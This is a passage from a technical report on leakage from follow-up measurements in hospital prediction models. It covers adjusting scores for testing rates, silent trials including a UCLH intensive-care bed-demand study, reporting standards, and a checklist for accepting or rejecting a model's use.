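| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The screened model found fewer discharges but gave more accurate probabilities. Its relying less on words that revealed the plan may not explain this, because blanking out randomly chosen words might have had a similar effect, and the researchers did not run that control.

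In Cho and colleagues' own example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", the method blanks out only "tomorrow", so the rest of the sentence still reveals the plan. The selection of notes may have leaked information too. For patients who stayed longer, they describe excluding notes from the day before discharge onwards. This could leave in notes from two or three days after surgery, which would show that the patient hadn't gone home the next day. But they also say they used only notes from the day of surgery, so it isn't clear whether this affected the results.

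In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, the same group combined notes with other hospital data. Before screening, one tree-based model found 51 of 70 next-day discharges. After screening, that model and two other tree-based models flagged no patients at the usual threshold of 0.5, although their AUROCs were still between 0.89 and 0.91. A lower threshold might have made them useful again.

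These results don't isolate the effect of screening, however. About 22% of patients went home the next day in the first evaluation, but the scores after screening imply a rate of only about 4%. With an outcome that rare, few patients may have a predicted risk above 0.5 anyway. The rarer outcome also lowers the Brier score by itself. Predicting the average risk for everyone would give a score of 0.17 at the 22% rate and 0.04 at the 4% rate, so the reported fall from 0.09 to 0.02 isn't good evidence that the predicted probabilities improved.

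Screening can also remove information that the model may legitimately use. A bed-planning model, for example, should use a surgeon's note that a patient will go home tomorrow.

### Signals prompted by suspicion

These remedies don't reliably remove signals that were available at prediction time but exist because staff were already worried. For example, an early lactate order passes the time check. Carrying its result forward keeps the signal in every later row, and hiding follow-ups doesn't affect it.

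Lübberstedt and colleagues tried to limit such signals in their inputs. They kept 39 routine blood tests out of 272 types, which still left about 71% of the measurements. They averaged repeats from the same day, since staff often repeat a test quickly when they are concerned. They also filled gaps so that the model would rely less on which tests staff had ordered. These steps suit a model that predicts two years ahead from a completed window. But in a model that predicts at 08:00, averaging the day's results would leak the evening creatinine.

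The researchers didn't report how much accuracy they lost by excluding the other 233 types of test. Some signs of staff concern may also remain in the data, because staff can order routine tests on more days for a patient they are worried about.

### Choosing a remedy

| Situation | Remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The table combines several sources or summarises a period | Cut every source at prediction time first, and check the latest record read | Wrong or missing availability times |
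| A live model has gaps in its inputs | Fill them from earlier results only | Old values |
| The window is complete and the outcome comes later | Fill gaps and read in both directions within the window | Results that arrive after the window ends |
| One model must work with and without follow-ups | Hide all later information together in some training rows | Some loss of accuracy when follow-ups are available |
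| The model runs at a few fixed times | Train a separate model for each time | Less data for each model, and jumps between scores |
| Past patients have follow-ups, but new patients won't have them yet | Use the follow-ups as extra training targets | Uncertain benefit with large datasets |
| Notes reveal a plan that the model shouldn't use | Blank out the revealing words and retrain | Other wording that reveals the same plan |
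| The model should warn staff before they suspect a problem | Favour routine inputs, and test predictions made before staff act | Routine tests can still reflect suspicion |

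## What the gap means for use in hospitals

A test score measures a model's accuracy for the mix of patients in the test set. If the model relies on follow-up measurements, its accuracy on a ward depends on how many patients there have such a measurement when the model runs.

### Adjusting a score for the share of patients with a follow-up

In the earlier linear example, the model trained with the evening creatinine has a mean squared error of 0.307 for patients who have an evening value and 0.751 for patients who don't. The variance is 1 in both groups, so these errors correspond to R² values of 0.69 and 0.25. If 80% of the test patients have an evening value, the error for the whole test set is:

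$$0.8 \times 0.307 + 0.2 \times 0.751 = 0.396$$

The developer would report an R² of about 0.60, but the same model's R² is 0.25 on the 08:00 round, when no patient has an evening value yet.

| Share of patients with an evening value | R², model trained with it | R², model trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.36 |

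The first model is more accurate than the second only if more than a quarter of patients have an evening value when it runs. A developer who compared the two models on the 80% test set would choose the first, even for a morning round where it does worse.

The calculation averages squared errors because R² is built from a sum of squared errors over all patients. Averaging the two R² values gives the same answer here only because the groups have the same mean and variance. Suppose instead that two groups of equal size both have a mean squared error of 0.30, but the true values have a variance of 1.0 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. The R² values are then 0.70 and 0.25, which average 0.475. With these same errors, the correct overall R² is 0.57 if the groups have the same mean (overall variance 0.70) and 0.68 if their means are 1 apart (overall variance 0.95).

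To adjust a published score, a hospital therefore needs the squared error, mean and variance for each group, and its own share of patients with a follow-up. AUROC can't be averaged across the groups either, because some of the pairs used to calculate it contain one patient from each group. The developer can instead reweight the test patients to match the hospital's mix and recalculate the AUROC.

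Both adjustments assume that accuracy within each group carries over to the new hospital, but it may not. If a hospital repeats fewer tests, its group without a repeat includes some patients whom another hospital would have tested again, and they are probably sicker than the rest of the group.

### Who lacks a follow-up result

At 20:00, the patients without a second creatinine result include recent arrivals and those whose first result was normal. Hospitals that repeat tests less often have more patients without a second result.

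Yang and colleagues argue that a model may lack its key inputs where resources are limited or staff are slower to recognise illness, which is where help is most needed. This is plausible, but they give no data on how much testing differs between hospitals or groups of patients.

*Feature-token clinical transformer for 24-h landmark mortality risk stratification* describes a model that uses the first 24 hours of data from intensive care patients with heart failure. Its AUROC was about 0.80. When the researchers cut the data to the first 12 hours without retraining the model, the AUROC fell to 0.775, and with only the first 6 hours it fell to 0.762. Hiding 15% of the observations lowered the AUROC by only 0.014, so a model that handles scattered gaps well may still do worse for newly admitted patients. The shorter windows removed first measurements as well as repeats, so the drop doesn't isolate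 the effect of follow-ups.

A hospital can measure the problem in its own records by counting how many patients have each input at each prediction time. It should do this separately for each ward and for new arrivals, because an overall figure can hide large differences. In the linear example, if 80% of patients on one ward have an evening value and 30% on another, the model's R² is 0.60 on the first ward and 0.38 on the second. With equal numbers of patients, the combined R² is 0.49, which is too low for the first ward and too high for the second.

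### When testing habits change after launch

The share of patients with a follow-up can also change while a model is in use. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* points out that hospital procedures partly determine which tests staff order, and that recording procedures change over time. If a hospital cut unnecessary blood tests and the share of patients with an evening creatinine by 20:00 fell from 80% to 40%, the R² of the unchanged model in the linear example would fall from 0.60 to 0.43.

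More testing can cause errors too. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20% of those with a repeat test died, compared with 5% of those without. A model that used only whether the test was repeated would correctly predict 110 deaths in total. If the hospital then repeated the test for everyone, the model would give every patient a risk of 20% and predict 200 deaths, even though the patients were no sicker. The prediction would be wrong because a repeat test would no longer mean that a doctor was worried.

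When doctors use a model's predictions to choose treatments, they change the practice on which the predictions were based. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prediction paradox. One of its examples is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. Those patients probably did well because hospitals had treated them intensively, so sending them home because of the low score could have harmed them.

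Van Geloven and colleagues write about treatment, but Groenwold warned that the same can happen with tests. Suppose a model has learned that repeat creatinine tests go with higher risk. If a patient gets a high score and a doctor responds by repeating the test, the new order raises the score further, even if the patient hasn't changed. A patient with a low score may get no repeat, so a mistake in that score can go uncorrected for longer. Retraining on records from after the launch doesn't remove the problem, because doctors would have ordered many of the repeats in those records only because of the model's scores.

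Hospitals can watch for this by tracking each month how many patients have each input recorded when the model makes its prediction, and how often staff repeat tests after high and low scores. If either figure shifts, the hospital should measure the model's accuracy again on recent patients. Models that use only routine inputs are less exposed, although a ward can change which tests are routine.

### Running the model silently

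A hospital can run the model silently on live data before staff see any scores. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this tests whether inputs arrive reliably, whether missing data change in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the model impractical. Yang and colleagues add that the hospital can measure performance separately at each stage of care.

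If a model may depend on follow-up measurements, the team should save every input exactly as it stood when the model ran. After the patients have gone home, the team can score the model on both the saved inputs and the finished records. Because both scores cover the same patients, the difference shows how much the model gained from information that arrived late or that staff later corrected.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was true of the patients on site. Silent trials have no formal guidelines, though an international project called CANAIRI is developing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

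### One pair of models on archived and live data

A study at University College London Hospitals shows how a silent run can change the choice of model. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would need intensive care after planned surgery, then combined the individual predictions to forecast how many beds each of three sites would need.

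The researchers built two models. The simpler one used 31 routine inputs, such as blood results, age and the planned length of the operation. The fuller one used 38, including details from the booking form and the assessment before surgery. They tested both on 5,799 archived operations from 2023, then ran them silently on 710 operations over three weeks in 2024. They also compared both models with the hospital's existing system, which counts the intensive care beds that staff have requested in the record.

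| Method, one day before surgery | AUROC, archived / live | Share of intensive care admissions found, archived / live | Error in daily bed forecast at the largest site, archived / live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler model | 0.91 / 0.88 | 55% / 39% | 1.10 / 1.28 |
| Fuller model | 0.92 / 0.88 | 61% / 46% | 0.98 / 1.37 |
| Existing system | (not given) | 80% / 61% | 0.96 / 1.64 |

The forecast error is the root mean square error, in beds. On archived data, the existing system had the smallest error and the simpler model the largest. On live data, the order reversed. The simpler model also beat the fuller one at the other two sites, but the existing system was still the best of the three at one of them.

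The archive contained entries that weren't yet in the record when the models ran live. Booking and assessment fields were 85–95% complete in the archived data but 45–55% complete in the live data. Laboratory results and details of the operation were 90–95% complete in both. The late entries inflated the archived scores in the same way that an evening creatinine would, although none of them was a repeat blood test.

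The completeness figures are firmer evidence than the change in ranking. Only 81 patients in the silent run went to intensive care, and the forecast errors have no confidence intervals, so chance may have affected the ranking. The patients also differed, since 11.4% went to intensive care in the live data and 16.5% in the archived test set. For the simpler model, the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC overlap (0.84–0.92 live and 0.90–0.92 archived), but the intervals for the share of admissions it found do not (29–49% live and 51–58% archived). A hospital that looked only at AUROC would have missed the larger change. Hunter and colleagues could have isolated the effect of late entries by scoring the same 710 operations again from the finished records.

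Other live tests found smaller differences:

- A model of the length of children's heart-related hospital stays ran silently for six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a mean accuracy of 0.776, consistent with the earlier test. The model worked from admission data, which may be why it held up.
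- *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* prediction model reports a statistically significant but modest fall in AUROC. The original data included outpatients, whereas the live test covered inpatients, so the fall may not come from the inputs.
- In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, the researchers carefully matched each live input to its archived equivalent, but the distributions of the inputs still differed.

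### What a silent run can't show

A silent run can't show whether the model helps patients, because nobody acts on its predictions. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same point about staff workload. A silent run also can't show how the model would change which tests doctors order, because they order them without seeing its predictions. To measure these effects, a hospital has to show the scores to some staff and compare the results with similar care given without the scores. It could, for example, introduce the model on randomly chosen wards first.

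### What the reporting standards require

Two recent standards for prediction models cover the timing of inputs. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list what researchers should report. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, give reviewers questions for judging a model's quality, the risk of bias in its evaluation, and whether it suits the intended use. These items matter most for follow-up measurements:

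| Item | What it covers | Example for the 08:00 mortality model |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI 3b | The model's purpose, its users and its place in the care pathway | Doctors use it to decide whom to see first |
| TRIPOD+AI 9b | How and when each input was measured | Creatinine comes from the 06:00 round |
| TRIPOD+AI 16 | Differences between the development and evaluation data | The second hospital repeats fewer tests |
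| TRIPOD+AI 20b | The amount of missing data | 12% of patients have no creatinine by 08:00 |
| TRIPOD+AI 27a | How to handle unavailable inputs in use | The software gives no score without a creatinine |
| PROBAST+AI 2.4 | Whether the inputs were available when the model was meant to be used | The evening creatinine fails this question |

A paper can follow TRIPOD+AI and still describe a flawed model, because the checklist covers reporting and isn't meant for judging quality. Researchers could also answer item 9b with the time of the blood draw and leave out when doctors could see the result. The variable availability statement described earlier would supply that missing time.

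PROBAST+AI addresses the problem more directly. Its data leakage question defines leakage as development data getting into the evaluation, so a table that includes the evening creatinine can pass. A reviewer needs question 2.4 to catch the evening creatinine, but that question would still miss the 06:20 blood-culture order, which was available by the time of the prediction.

In the United States, a regulator's authorisation alone doesn't show whether a model helps patients. HealthDay (2026) describes a study of 1,357 AI medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. The researchers searched trial registers and publications, so they could have missed tests that manufacturers kept private.

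### Using a model only after the repeat

If a model is accurate only with the follow-up result, a hospital can still use it once that result is back. At 20:00, a model that estimates the risk of dying overnight can legitimately use both of stay A's creatinine results. Yang and colleagues recommend using a model only after clinicians have recognised a problem, if that is the use the evidence supports. Such a model could help staff decide which of the patients they are already worried about should get an intensive care bed.

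Limiting the score to patients who already have a follow-up measurement works best if the software withholds the score until that measurement is in the record. The hospital should judge the model only on patients who had a follow-up by the time the score would be used, and report how many patients would get no score. The score must also arrive before doctors make the decision it is meant to inform. If they choose the treatment at 08:00, a more accurate score at 20:00 is too late to help with that choice.

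One risk is that staff take a missing score as a sign that the patient is safe. Another is that they order a repeat test just to get a score, which would bring healthier patients into the scored group and could make the model less accurate.

A follow-up value that is available in time may still be unsuitable for some purposes. Suppose the morning creatinine is missing, and a doctor at 20:00 wants to know whether the evening value of 1.9 is a rise. A model that relies heavily on the evening value will tend to estimate a morning value close to 1.9. If the patient's creatinine rose sharply, that estimate would hide the rise.

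### Accept, restrict or reject

A reviewer should judge a model for one stated use at a time, since the same model can be acceptable at 20:00 but not at 08:00. Any one entry in the last column is enough reason to reject the proposed use until better evidence is available.

| What to check | Accept | Restrict | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of inputs | Availability times show that every input was visible at prediction time | Some inputs come later, and the hospital can run the model after they arrive | Later inputs remain, or nobody knows when they became visible |
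| Accuracy without follow-ups | A retrained model is accurate enough on all the intended patients | The model is accurate enough only for patients who have a follow-up | The only score comes from a table that includes follow-ups |
| Claims of early warning | Accuracy holds before several recognition proxies, with comparable time windows | The model works only after staff order tests, so they use it to rank patients they already suspect are ill | The developer claims early warning but has tested only the whole stay |
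| Fit with the hospital | Accuracy is adequate on each ward and for new arrivals | Accuracy is adequate on some wards, and the hospital uses the model only there | The hospital doesn't know how many patients lack the key inputs |
| Silent run | Live inputs and accuracy match the earlier test, or remain good enough | The model works at some prediction times but not others | Key inputs are often missing live, and accuracy is no better than current practice |
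| Changes after launch | The hospital tracks testing habits and has a rule for switching the model off | The hospital can monitor only a few wards, so it starts there | Nobody is responsible for monitoring |
| Claims of benefit | A comparative study found better care or outcomes | There is no such study yet, so the hospital uses the model only within a trial | The developer presents AUROC as proof that patients benefit |
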